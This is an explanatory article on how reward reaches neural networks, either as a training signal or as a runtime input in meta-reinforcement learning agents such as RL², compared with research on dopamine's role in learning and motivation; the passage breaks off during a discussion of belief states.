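# Reward as a runtime input: meta-reinforcement learning, reward-conditioned policies and the comparison with dopamine

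## Two ways reward can reach a network

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program acts, its result is scored with a number called the reward, and a learning rule makes high-scoring actions more likely. When the program is a neural network, reward can reach it in two ways. Reward can change the network's stored connection strengths during training, in which case the network never receives the reward as data. It can also be an input while the network acts, alongside other inputs such as camera images or text. Standard methods use only the first route. Several designs use both, and these can be compared with dopamine, a brain chemical that is involved in learning from reward and also affects how readily and how hard an animal acts in the moment.

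### A two-button game

We can introduce the vocabulary with a small game. A screen shows two buttons, and the player presses one each round. The left button gives one point on 20% of presses, and the right button on 80%. An episode is ten rounds.

The agent is the program that plays. Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each action. The observed situation is the state, s, which in this game is the same picture of two buttons every round. The reward, r, is 1 if the agent gets a point and 0 if it doesn't, and the return is the sum of rewards over the episode. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a point now counts for more than a point later. This game is short enough to leave out discounting, which is the same as setting γ to 1. Value is the expected return from the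 present situation onward. A policy that presses each button half the time earns half a point per round on average, so its value is 5 at the start and 4.5 with nine rounds left.

The smallest network that can play this game has a single weight, w, and computes the probability of pressing right as 1/(1 + e^(−w)). When w is zero, the probability is one half. Weights persist from round to round, and only training changes them. Activations are temporary values that the network computes from its input as it runs. In this network, the only activation is the probability. Larger networks can carry some activations over from one step to the next, which gives them a memory without changing the weights.

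### Reward in the training update

Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights in whatever direction raises the expected return. Write θ for all the weights together, τ for one possible episode (a list of states and actions) and R(τ) for its return. The quantity to maximize is the average return over episodes, each counted by its probability under the current policy:

J(θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) · R(τ)

Murphy's derivation then takes three steps. The first is to differentiate with respect to the weights. They affect which episodes occur, but not what a given episode pays, so the gradient sign applies only to p:

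∇J(θ) = Σ ∇p(τ; θ) · R(τ)

The return is already a plain multiplier at this point. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it a constant factor, and this is what lets the method work with scores that nobody can differentiate, such as the measured running speed of a piece of code. Next, the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p turns the sum into an average over episodes that the agent actually plays:

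∇J(θ) = E[ ∇log p(τ; θ) · R(τ) ]

Finally, the probability of an episode is a product of the starting state's probability, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The logarithm makes the product a sum, and the parts that belong to the environment contain no θ, so they drop out:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · R(τ) ]

The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) gives the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more probable. R sets how far to move, and a negative R reverses the direction. The policy π depends only on the state sₜ and the weights θ, not directly on R.

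In the game, suppose that w is 0, an episode lasts one round, the learning rate is 1 and the agent presses right. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5. If the button gives a point, w rises to 0.5 and the agent will press right next time with probability 62%. If it gives nothing, w stays at 0. If it took a point away, w would fall to −0.5 and the probability to 38%.

REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, plays an episode, makes this update and repeats. Its updates are noisy. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a chess program that plays a perfect opening, blunders in the middle game and loses, after which the update makes all the good opening moves less likely. The usual remedies replace R with a different number. One uses the return-to-go, which counts only the rewards that come after the action, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. Another subtracts a baseline,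 usually an estimate of value.

Actor-critic methods go further and learn the value estimate V alongside the policy. The policy is the actor and V the critic. After each step they compute a reward prediction error (RPE):

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The error is the reward received, plus the new estimate of future reward, minus the old estimate. If the half-and-half player wins the first round, the error is 1 + 4.5 − 5, or +0.5; if it misses, the error is −0.5. The error then replaces R in the policy update and also corrects the critic. The policy does not receive the error as an input in either case. Jaeger and Geiger point out that the critic is useful only in training and that practitioners discard it afterwards, so it can use labels or simulator data that the policy will never have.

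Designers often build the actor and critic as one network with two outputs, as Murphy describes. Both outputs then use the same internal layers, so activations that reflect expected reward may well affect what the agent does. But that expectation comes from the state and past training. Computing the RPE also requires the reward that has just arrived, which is still not an input to the network.

Once training in the game ends and w is fixed, the probability of pressing right depends only on w and the picture. It stays the same if the operator stops giving rewards, or swaps the odds so that the left button becomes the good one. The agent will keep pressing right at a loss until training resumes. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out a practical consequence in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. Engineers can train a robot with thermal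 cameras, motion capture and accelerometers that are there only to measure its reward, and then deploy it without them. This assumes that the state contains no information about reward. If the screen also showed a running score, the network could learn to read it, and reward would then be an input even if nobody had intended it.

### Reward as an input

Now change the game so that a coin toss before each session decides which button is the good one. A policy of the form π(a | s) can average no more than half a point per round, however long it trains, because the picture never shows how the coin fell. The missing evidence is in the payouts. So give the policy its own last action and last reward, and a memory m made of activations carried over from earlier rounds:

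π(aₜ | sₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, mₜ)

This helps a good deal even without the memory. An agent that follows the fixed rule "repeat a button that gave a point, switch after one that did not" presses the better button 80% of the time from the second round onward and earns 0.68 points a round. An agent with memory can do better still by keeping a tally of hits and misses for each button. Murphy's Bayesian treatment of such games shows that this tally holds all the available evidence, and an agent that keeps it can approach 0.8 points a round in a long session.

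This is the setting of meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains why the network needs reward as an input. In most problems with hidden information, designers leave reward out of the agent's observations. In meta-reinforcement learning, the reward function is part of what is hidden, so the agent has to see past rewards to work out which actions are rewarded. The survey calls the slow training across tasks the outer loop and the fast adaptation within one task the inner loop. Some methods run the inner loop through further weight updates. A network that receives its rewards as input can run it entirely in activations, while the outer loop remains an ordinary policy-gradient method. Reward then both scales the policy-gradient update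 and serves as an input to the policy π.

In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network that receives only the history of its own actions and rewards, with no image or coordinates. They used a policy-gradient method with an added term that pulled the network's actions towards those of an expert policy with normal observations. Compared with a policy that sees the state, the network reached 95% of the performance at steering a point to a target, 66% at balancing a pole and 70% in a car-racing game. Changing all the colours on the screen made little difference to it, because it never saw the screen.

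Reward in the steering task falls with distance from the target, so the network can infer its position from how the reward changes as it moves. This method works less well as the number of dimensions grows. With a history of fixed length, the policy earned 99% of the maximum reward in one dimension and 57% in six. The racing car also sometimes strayed from the centre line to collect more reward readings before correcting its course. Reward in this design serves as a measure of distance, and the results don't seem to require any other description.

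An agent may also need its past rewards as an input when it has nothing left to learn about the environment. Vamplew and Foale consider a two-step game with two kinds of points, in which the final score is the smaller of the two totals. The first step gives four points of one kind or the other at random, and at the second step the agent chooses which kind to collect. If the agent receives the running totals as an input, it can always choose the kind it lacks and score 4. Otherwise it has to guess, and it averages 2. The policy that uses the totals still needs its rewards after deployment, even though it has stopped learning. If the instruments that measure reward fail, it can no longer play properly, even if every other sensor works.

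All of these inputs are reports: the environment produces the number after the event. A policy can instead take a target, a figure for reward that has yet to come:

π(aₜ | sₜ, desired return)

Suppose again that the right button is always the good one, and a designer trains a network to imitate a log of past episodes, each labelled with the total reward it earned. The network will mostly press right when given the number 8, as the players did in episodes that earned about 8, and mostly press left when given 2. The number selects among ways of playing that the weights already hold, and it can select the bad way as easily as the good one. It provides no evidence about which button is good.

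In practice, an input can combine a target and a report. The true return-to-go is unknown while an episode is still running, so many systems start from a chosen figure and subtract each reward as it arrives, as *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes. After one win, the target of 8 becomes 7, and the input now reflects something that happened. But the operator still chooses the starting figure, which may be unrelated to the return the environment can give.

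### The frozen-weight test

To find out whether a reward input does anything, hold the weights fixed and vary only the input. Any change in behaviour must then come through inputs and activations. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, give a version for agents that act on a record of past experience, which they call the context. Present the same observation o with two different contexts, C and C′, and measure the distance between the two resulting distributions over actions:

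Δ(o; C, C′) = D( π(· | o, C) ‖ π(· | o, C′) )

The distance is zero for the plain policy with one weight, whatever the payouts have been. It is as large as possible for the rule that repeats a button after a payout, since a hit and a miss on the same button lead to opposite presses. Run and Ding also require that the context with better evidence about the current task lead to a higher return. Without this second requirement, a network that only became erratic after a missed payout would pass.

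The same test applies to language models. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes a set-up in which the prompt accumulates a model's earlier attempts, each with its reward written out as text. The model's distribution over answers shifts from one attempt to the next while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning when the record improves later attempts. A target alone does not qualify, because changing it from 8 to 2 changes what a frozen network does without the network learning anything about the task. Moeini and colleagues exclude many return-conditioned policies from their survey because these do not improve as experience accumulates.

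Passing the test shows that reward has an effect at run time. For each design, we must still ask whether the reward input is a motivational channel or just another observation. A motivational channel is a signal about expected reward that changes how readily and how hard an agent acts at that moment, without changing its weights. The speed or effort of an action is called its vigor, which is distinct from the choice of action.

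Choices alone will rarely show whether a reward input acts as evidence or as motivation. In the coin-toss game, both accounts predict that the agent returns to a button that has just paid. A better test would also let the agent decide how fast to press and whether to skip a round, and would keep the odds fixed throughout training so that the last payout gives no new information about them. An input that serves only as evidence should then have no effect, while a motivational one would still make the agent press either button faster and skip fewer rounds after a run of payouts.

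Even this comparison has a weakness, because a reward input can both carry information and drive vigor. If fast presses are penalized and some sessions give more reward than others, a network could learn to press faster after a reward because the reward is evidence of a rich session. The reward input allows this response but doesn't guarantee it. The policy gradient produces the response only where it raises the return, so the training tasks matter as much as the presence of the input.

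## What dopamine does to behaviour in the moment

Dopamine is the biological model for a motivational channel. The cells that release it sit in the midbrain and send fibres mainly to the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that helps to select and start actions. Some fibres also run to the prefrontal cortex. Most of the experiments below concern the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum. Researchers still disagree about how dopamine there can affect both learning and current behaviour.

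### The learning role

When researchers first recorded dopamine cells in monkeys in the 1980s, they saw brief bursts of firing at stimuli that made the animals move, and interpreted the bursts as a kind of arousal. *What does dopamine mean?* (Berke, 2018) describes how this view changed in the 1990s. The cells' firing resembles a reward prediction error because they respond to an unexpected stimulus that predicts reward, but often stop responding once the stimulus itself becomes expected.

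Suppose a light always comes just before a squirt of juice worth 1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the error is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. After training, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1 and the juice adds nothing to it, so the error is 1 at the light and 0 at the juice. If the juice fails to come, the error is −1. Dopamine cells behave in much the same way. Their burst moves from the juice to the light, and they pause when an expected reward does not arrive.

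Dopamine also acts on the connections between cells. A striatal cell receives signals through small spines, and a spine grows when an incoming signal, activity in the cell and dopamine coincide. This is close to the actor-critic update. The change in the connection affects behaviour later, when the animal meets the same situation again.

If dopamine did nothing else, an animal that suddenly lost it would carry on as before until new learning altered its habits.

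### Rats that will not work for food

In the 1970s researchers became able to destroy dopamine pathways selectively. Rats with these lesions hardly moved, though they would swim if put in cold water. They also ate food placed in their mouths and showed signs of enjoying it but, as Berke describes, would not make an effort to get it. Similarly, some people with severe dopamine loss barely move but will get up and run when a fire alarm sounds.

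In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the literature and presented a new study of dopamine depletion. They proposed that dopamine controls incentive salience, the quality that makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive enough to pursue. They concluded that dopamine does not produce the pleasure of a reward or the learning that depends on that pleasure. Researchers who hold this view call incentive salience "wanting" and the pleasure "liking".

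Lesions alone can't show whether dopamine affects behaviour directly or through learning. Berke points out that a lasting lack of dopamine might act as a constant negative prediction error and push the learned value of every action towards zero, in which case the rats would have learned that acting wasn't worthwhile. Drugs that block dopamine receptors can produce a gradual decline of this sort. To separate the two roles, an experimenter has to change dopamine briefly and see whether behaviour changes before the animal has had anything to learn from.

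### Half a second of extra dopamine

Berke's laboratory did this with rats, in a task much like the two-button game. On each trial a port lit up. The rat could put its nose in, wait about a second for a burst of noise, and then move to a port on the left or the right. Each side delivered a sugar pellet on 10, 50 or 90% of visits, and the odds changed without warning. The rat could begin a trial whenever it liked, so its delay in starting, called the latency, measured its willingness to work. Rats began sooner when more of their recent trials had earned a pellet.

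The researchers measured dopamine in the accumbens in two ways. Microdialysis collected fluid through a probe, one sample a minute. Of the 19 chemicals they tested, dopamine had by far the strongest relationship with the rate of reward, although reward rate explained only 15% of its variation. Voltammetry, which detects dopamine as an electric current at a fine electrode, took ten readings a second. In these readings, dopamine rose in steps as the rat entered the first port, heard the noise and then heard the click that announced a pellet, and it fell once the rat had the food. In all six rats, these changes matched a model's estimate of value better than they matched the model's prediction error.

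To test for cause, the researchers gave the dopamine cells a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could make them fire. They switched the laser on for half a second in a random 30% of trials. When it came on with the light at the first port, rats that were not already waiting there began that trial sooner, with the median latency falling from 2.64 to 2.16 seconds. Their later choices of side did not change. When the laser came on instead as the rat entered a side port, the rat became more likely to pick that side on the next trial, whether or not it had received a pellet, but its latency on that next trial did not change. Silencing the cells had the opposite effect in each case.

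A burst of dopamine can therefore alter current behaviour or later choices, depending on when it comes. A rat's connections can't be frozen, so the effect on latency is about as close to the frozen-weight test as an experiment on a living animal can get. Berke puts the delay between stimulation and its effects on behaviour at a couple of hundred milliseconds, which leaves little time for learning. The stimulated trials also came at random, so anything the rat learned from them would have carried over to the comparison trials.

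The extra dopamine made the rats more likely to set off for the port, but they did not move there any faster. If they were already waiting at the ports, it made them slightly slower, apparently because it triggered stray turning movements on some trials. Results also vary with the task. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that stimulation at the outcome left the next choice unchanged but shortened the wait before the next trial.

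### Two readings of the ramp

The rise in dopamine as an animal nears a reward is called a ramp, and it is hard to explain with the learning account. A well-trained rat can predict the reward all the way along, so the prediction error should stay near zero. Value should rise, though, because a closer reward is discounted less.

It is hard to tell whether dopamine signals value or prediction error, partly because voltammetry readings drift. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the level at the start of each trial, but Berke warns that this can make one signal look like the other. Suppose that dopamine reflects value and jumps to 1 when a click announces a pellet. The jump might start from 0.2 if the rat had low expectations and from 0.8 if it had high ones. After the subtraction, only the rises of 0.8 and 0.2 remain, and they look just like prediction errors. Berke's laboratory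 therefore compared pairs of rewarded trials only seconds apart. After an unexpected reward, the starting level was higher on the second trial and the peak was about the same, as expected if dopamine signals value.

A recent dual-process model offers a different explanation, in which ramps are prediction errors after all. In this model the brain has two estimates of value. The cached estimate sits in the connections of the striatum and changes slowly, through prediction errors. The brain works out the inferred estimate from what it knows about the world, such as the distance to a goal. Both enter the error that trains the cached estimate:

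δ = r + γ[k · V_inferred(s′) + (1 − k) · V_cached(s′)] − V_cached(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one and k sets the mix of cached and inferred values. The inferred estimate contributes only to the new prediction of reward. Suppose an animal has just discovered a reward of 1 at the end of a track. Its cached values are still all 0, but it can infer values of 0.64, 0.8 and 1 for the last three points on the way. With γ at 0.8 and k at 0.5, the errors on reaching those points ramp up from 0.26 to 0.32 to 0.40. The ramp flattens as the cached values approach the inferred ones.

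Two results support this. When mice ran between rewards at the two ends of a track, their dopamine ramps gradually shrank with long training and returned when the experimenters changed which places gave rewards. In a virtual corridor, a sudden jump towards the goal produced a pulse of dopamine that was larger for longer jumps. Both results are hard to explain if dopamine simply follows value. However, the model assumes that the brain can infer values separately from the striatum, and doesn't explain how.

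This dispute concerns what dopamine normally represents. Extra dopamine made the rats begin work sooner, and that holds on either reading.

### How cells might tell learning from acting

If dopamine serves both learning and motivation, the cells that receive it need some way to distinguish the two signals. Berke rejects the common explanation that fast changes in dopamine are for learning and slow ones are for motivation. Much of the evidence for slow changes comes from microdialysis, which often averages over many minutes. When his laboratory sampled every minute, dopamine varied as fast as the sampling could detect. There is also no direct evidence that the background firing of dopamine cells rises and falls with motivation.

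He suggests instead that the cells' firing mainly serves learning, while other chemicals act on the ends of their fibres and adjust dopamine release there to suit current behaviour. The amygdala, for example, can alter dopamine release in the accumbens even when the midbrain area that supplies the dopamine is inactive. Later recordings in the same rat task fit this proposal, because dopamine release in the core of the accumbens followed expected reward while the firing of identified dopamine cells did not.

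Another chemical, acetylcholine, may act as the switch. Some striatal cells release it almost continuously, and it holds back changes in the connections between cells. These cells fall silent for about 150 milliseconds when unexpected cues make dopamine cells fire in bursts. Dopamine that arrives during this pause could change connections, while dopamine at other times would only make the receiving cells more or less excitable. Berke calls the idea speculative and incomplete. Artificial networks don't need such a switch, because reward reaches the learning rule and the network's input by separate routes.

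### The cost of being slow

Why should expected reward affect the speed of an action at all? Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, give an answer based on costs. In their model, an animal chooses an action and also the time τ that it will take. Acting fast costs effort, C/τ, where C depends on the action. Acting slowly costs time in which the animal could have been earning something else. If it earns rewards at an average rate R, this opportunity cost is Rτ. The best τ makes the total as small as possible:

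cost(τ) = C/τ + Rτ

Differentiating gives −C/τ² + R. This is zero when τ² = C/R, so the best latency is

τ* = √(C/R)

Take C = 4 and R = 1. The best latency is 2 seconds, with effort and lost time costing 2 each. Now let R rise to 4. If the animal still took 2 seconds, its effort would cost 2 and its lost time 8, or 10 in all. The best latency is now 1 second, which costs 4 + 4 = 8. Making the surroundings four times as rich halves the latency. (The paper's main text describes latency as inversely proportional to the reward rate, but its appendix derives this square root.)

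The formula, which applies when an action's timing does not affect its reward, leaves that reward out. A higher R should therefore speed up everything the animal does. This would explain why hungry rats are jumpy and even groom quickly, since food is worth more to them and so they lose more by wasting time.

Niv and colleagues propose that the background level of dopamine represents R. If so, a drug that lowered it would slow an animal immediately, without any learning. They simulated dopamine loss by cutting R by 60%, which by the formula makes latencies 58% longer. The simulation reproduced a known effect of accumbens lesions, which barely reduce lever pressing when each press earns a pellet but reduce it severely when a pellet takes many presses. When each press earns a pellet, the simulated rats spend most of the session eating, so slower pressing has little effect on the total number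 of presses.

In one maze, a rat can climb a barrier for four pellets or take an open path for one. Healthy hungry rats usually climb, but rats with dopamine lesions come to prefer the open path. Niv and colleagues attribute this change in choice to learning from weakened prediction errors. They predict that on its first trial after the lesion, a rat should still choose the barrier but act more slowly.

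*Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) found evidence against the opportunity-cost part of this theory. Healthy volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. In one task, squeezing harder finished the job sooner. In another, the duration was fixed and squeezing harder earned more. If dopamine signals the cost of lost time, levodopa should have increased force in the task where force saved time. It increased force only in the task where force earned more. The researchers concluded that dopamine affects how much effort a given reward is worth.

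Gan, Walton and Phillips, in *Dissociable cost and benefit encoding of future rewards by mesolimbic dopamine*, found a compatible result in rats, where dopamine release in the accumbens reflected the expected benefit but not the effort required, unless the effort was unusually low. So dopamine seems to affect vigor, but probably not by signalling how much reward the animal loses by taking longer. The square-root formula may still describe how an animal ought to set its pace, whether or not dopamine signals R, the average reward rate.

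### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Expected reward depends on the body as well as on what the world offers, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested whether a change in bodily state can alter how strongly a cue attracts an animal before the animal has learned anything in the new state.

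In one experiment, rats were trained with three metal levers that slid out of the cage wall. One lever always appeared before the rat received a squirt of water in its mouth that was about three times as salty as the sea. Another appeared before sugar water, and nothing followed the third. The rats did not have to press the levers. After at least 50 pairings, they nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

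The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a condition the animals had never been in before. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, even though that salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the sugar lever stayed the same and they continued to ignore the control lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever partly repelled them again, even though they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

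A learner that stores one value for each cue cannot do this. Its stored value for the salt lever would be negative, and it would have to taste the salt again, and like it, before the value could rise. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such cases. It combines the learned value V with a factor κ for the body's current condition, in one of two ways:

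incentive value = κ · V, or incentive value = V + log κ

When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and both versions give the learned value. Appetite raises κ above 1 and satiety lowers it. If the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3 and salt hunger raises κ to 5, multiplying them gives −6.5, which would make the lever more repellent. Adding the natural logarithm of κ instead gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, which makes the lever attractive. Zhang and colleagues therefore use multiplication where a cue only gains or loses strength, and addition where it changes sign. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt need not make sugar more attractive. The learned value does not change, which would explain how the effect can reverse without new learning.

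In the full model, κ applies only to the reward that is about to arrive. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two cues in a row followed by sugar, and used amphetamine to stimulate the dopamine system. They recorded from the ventral pallidum, which receives the output of the accumbens. The drug mainly strengthened the response to the cue just before the sugar, as the model predicts.

It is less certain that dopamine is responsible for the change in the salt experiment. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt cue and salt hunger together raised a marker of recent cell activity in the accumbens and in the midbrain area that contains dopamine cells, but the marker does not measure dopamine. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) discusses dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues. Rats that had learned a salt cue while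 in sodium balance, and were then tested while depleted, showed a dopamine response to the salt but not to the cue. In van Swieten and Bogacz's model, need scales learning as well as value, so an animal in balance learns little about salt and later hunger has almost no learned value to amplify. The model fits the recordings, but it does not readily explain why Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever the first time they saw it while hungry for salt.

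*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that directly blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens changed rats' water intake but not their salt appetite. The paper concludes that the motivation for salt doesn't require dopamine there, but leaves open that other kinds of motivation might.

The evidence for food and water is better. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat or drink their fill of one of two rewards and then choose between them. Dopamine release fell for the reward they had just had, and returned to its earlier pattern when they were hungry again. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports that dopamine cells in mice responded nearly twice as strongly to a water cue as to a food cue when the mice were thirsty,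 and more strongly to the food cue when they were hungry. But the researchers tested those mice hungry and thirsty on alternate days, so the mice could have learned what each reward was worth in each condition.

Animals sometimes need to experience a reward in a new state of need before that need changes what they do to get it. The essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares the salt result with work by Dickinson and Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty, they did not favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The results may differ because the salt lever appeared only seconds before the salt, whereas these rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In a related experiment, a change in hunger immediately affected how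 often rats opened the flap, but not how often they pressed the lever. An immediate effect of need may therefore be limited to cues and actions very close to the reward.

### Five properties to look for in a machine

These findings give us five properties to look for in an artificial agent. The first three spell out the definition of a motivational channel. Animals also have the other two, but a machine might have a motivational channel without them.

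1. The signal changes behaviour without a change in weights. The laser experiment is good evidence for this in rats, and few researchers now doubt that dopamine has some immediate effect. In a network, the frozen-weight test checks for it directly.

2. The signal reflects expected reward, and not only reward already received. A cue that announces a larger payout should affect the agent before the payout comes. This is contested for dopamine, because in the dual-process model a ramp shows the part of the expected reward that the cached values have yet to absorb, and it fades as they do so.

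3. The signal alters vigor as well as choice. That dopamine affects vigor is well established. Researchers disagree about whether it does so by signalling the cost of lost time or by changing how much effort a reward is worth.

4. The signal follows the needs of the body. A robot's nearest equivalent might be its battery level. The strict test would be to drain the battery for the first time, with the weights fixed, and see whether a cue for the charger becomes more attractive before the robot has ever recharged from that level. Dopamine's part in this is the most contested of the five. Its responses to food and water cues do follow need, but the salt experiments conflict, and in some tasks animals have to learn what a reward is worth in a new condition.

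5. The agent computes the signal itself. A rat's brain works out how much reward to expect from what the rat perceives and remembers, and nobody supplies the figure from outside, except in experiments with lasers and drugs. There is no dispute about this, only about whether the signal for current behaviour arises in the firing of dopamine cells or at the ends of their fibres. A network that receives a target return from its operator lacks this property, however strongly the number affects what it does.

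## Recurrent agents that are fed their last reward

In 2016 two groups independently trained the kind of agent that the coin-toss game requires. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, started from the observation that animals learn new tasks in far fewer attempts than artificial agents do. They proposed training a network to acquire a fast learning procedure instead of designing one by hand. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, had much the same aim but were more interested in families of tasks whose shared structure an agent could exploit. Both groups gave a recurrent network its last action and last reward as inputs, and researchers now often call either version RL².

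### The design, step by step

The activations that a recurrent network carries over from one step to the next make up its hidden state. Training moves through many related tasks. In the coin-toss game there are two, one for each way the coin can fall. We can call the whole time that an agent spends on one task a session. (Duan and colleagues call it a trial, and Wang and colleagues an episode.) In Duan's version, a session goes as follows:

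1. The training program draws a task at random and sets the hidden state to its starting value.
2. The network turns its input and hidden state into a probability for each action, and the program samples an action aₜ.
3. The environment returns a reward rₜ, a new state sₜ₊₁ and a flag dₜ, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise.
4. The network receives all of this, together with its own action, as its next input (sₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, dₜ). It updates its hidden state and chooses again.
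5. When an episode ends, the environment returns to a starting state but the hidden state carries on. Only at the end of the session does the program clear the hidden state and draw a new task.

Suppose the task is a maze with a hidden target, and each session is two runs through it. On the second run, the agent can use whatever information its hidden state kept from the first. The next session uses a different maze, so the old memory would be useless.

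The outer loop adjusts the weights θ to raise the average return over sessions:

J(θ) = E_task [ E_session [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] ]

The sum runs over the whole session. If training scored each run separately, the first run would get no credit for time saved on the second, and training would not encourage exploration that only helps later runs.

Duan and colleagues used a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy, while Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method. After training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and tested the network on new tasks. They also trained networks that received every input except the reward, and these played at chance level on all the button games, even the easiest.

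### What the agents achieved

Researchers call button games bandits, after the slot machine, and call the buttons arms. Duan and colleagues drew each arm's payout probability at random between 0 and 1 and compared their agent with algorithms people had designed for the problem. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from the evidence so far and plays the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 adds a bonus to the estimated payout of arms it has seldom tried. The Gittins index gives the optimal policy for endless play with discounting, though the researchers had to approximate it. The table gives average points per session.

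| Session | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 presses | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 presses | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 presses | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matched the best of these in short sessions but fell behind in the longest one. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index. It then did as well as the index, so its memory was large enough and the outer-loop training had caused the shortfall. The results were similar in random environments with ten states and five actions. RL² earned 156 points against 150 for the best designed algorithm with 10 episodes per session, but 1,914 against 1,974 with 100 episodes.

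In the maze task, the agent saw only images. It lost 0.04 points per step and gained 1 for reaching the target. On small mazes it had not seen in training, successful first attempts took 52 steps on average and second attempts 39. On larger mazes, the averages were 180 and 152. The agent sometimes forgot where the target had been and searched for it again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

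Wang and colleagues got comparable results. In a two-armed bandit with independent arms, their agent lost fewer points than Thompson sampling or UCB, though more than the Gittins index. When the reward probabilities drifted during a session, the agent gave more weight to recent results if the drift was fast. In a task from animal research, two unfamiliar pictures appeared repeatedly, and choosing one of them was always rewarded. A successfully trained agent guessed the first time and then chose the right picture every time, although only 43% of training runs with the best settings produced such an agent. They also reinterpret a navigation experiment by another group, in which an agent took about 100 steps to find a goal the first time and about 30 on each later visit.

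RL² has since become a standard baseline. Many later methods add a separate objective for identifying the agent's task, and their designers usually reported better results than RL². In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler change, in which a recurrent network reads the history of rewards and produces the weights of a second network, which then picks the action. This agent achieved the highest returns in three grid worlds and matched or beat the specialized methods in four simulated walking tasks. In the terms used so far, the generated weights are activations, because training changes only the weights of the first network.

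### The two-button game, worked through

One of Wang's bandits is simple enough to solve by hand. Either the left arm pays with probability 0.75 and the right with 0.25, or the reverse, and the two cases are equally likely at the start. Suppose that the agent presses left and gets a point. By Bayes' rule, the probability that left is the better arm is now

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

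It is easier to work with odds. A point on the left is three times as likely if left is better, so it multiplies the odds on left by 3. A miss on the left divides them by 3. Here are three presses in a row:

| Press | Result | Odds on left | Probability that left is better | Expected points from next left press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| left | point | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
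| left | point | 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| left | miss | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

Presses on the right work the other way round, with a point dividing the odds by 3 and a miss multiplying them. A single number m can therefore hold all the evidence. Write a = +1 for a left press and −1 for a right press. After each round,

m ← m + a · (2r − 1)

and the probability that left is better is 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵐ). The agent should press left when m is positive and right when it is negative. Both arms are equally informative in this game, so the agent never has to give up points to learn something.

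This policy differs from the rule of repeating a button after a point and switching after a miss. After two points and then a miss on the left, the rule switches to the right, but the Bayesian agent stays because the odds that left is the better button are still 3 to 1. Over a long session, the rule earns 0.625 points a round, while the Bayesian agent approaches 0.75.

The update for m is also a small recurrent network. Its weights are constant, its hidden state is m, and it needs r as an input, so it passes the frozen-weight test.

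### Activations as a belief

A trained RL² network has many more activations than this and nobody tells it Bayes' rule. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that its hidden state nevertheless does the job of m. They treat the identity of the task as a hidden part of the environment's state. An agent in such an environment needs a belief state, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given everything it has observed. In the button game, the general formula for updating a belief reduces to

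new belief in a task ∝ P(r | a, task) × old belief in that task

The reward r enters this formula only through its probability under each task, so the update does not depend on whether the reward is good to have.

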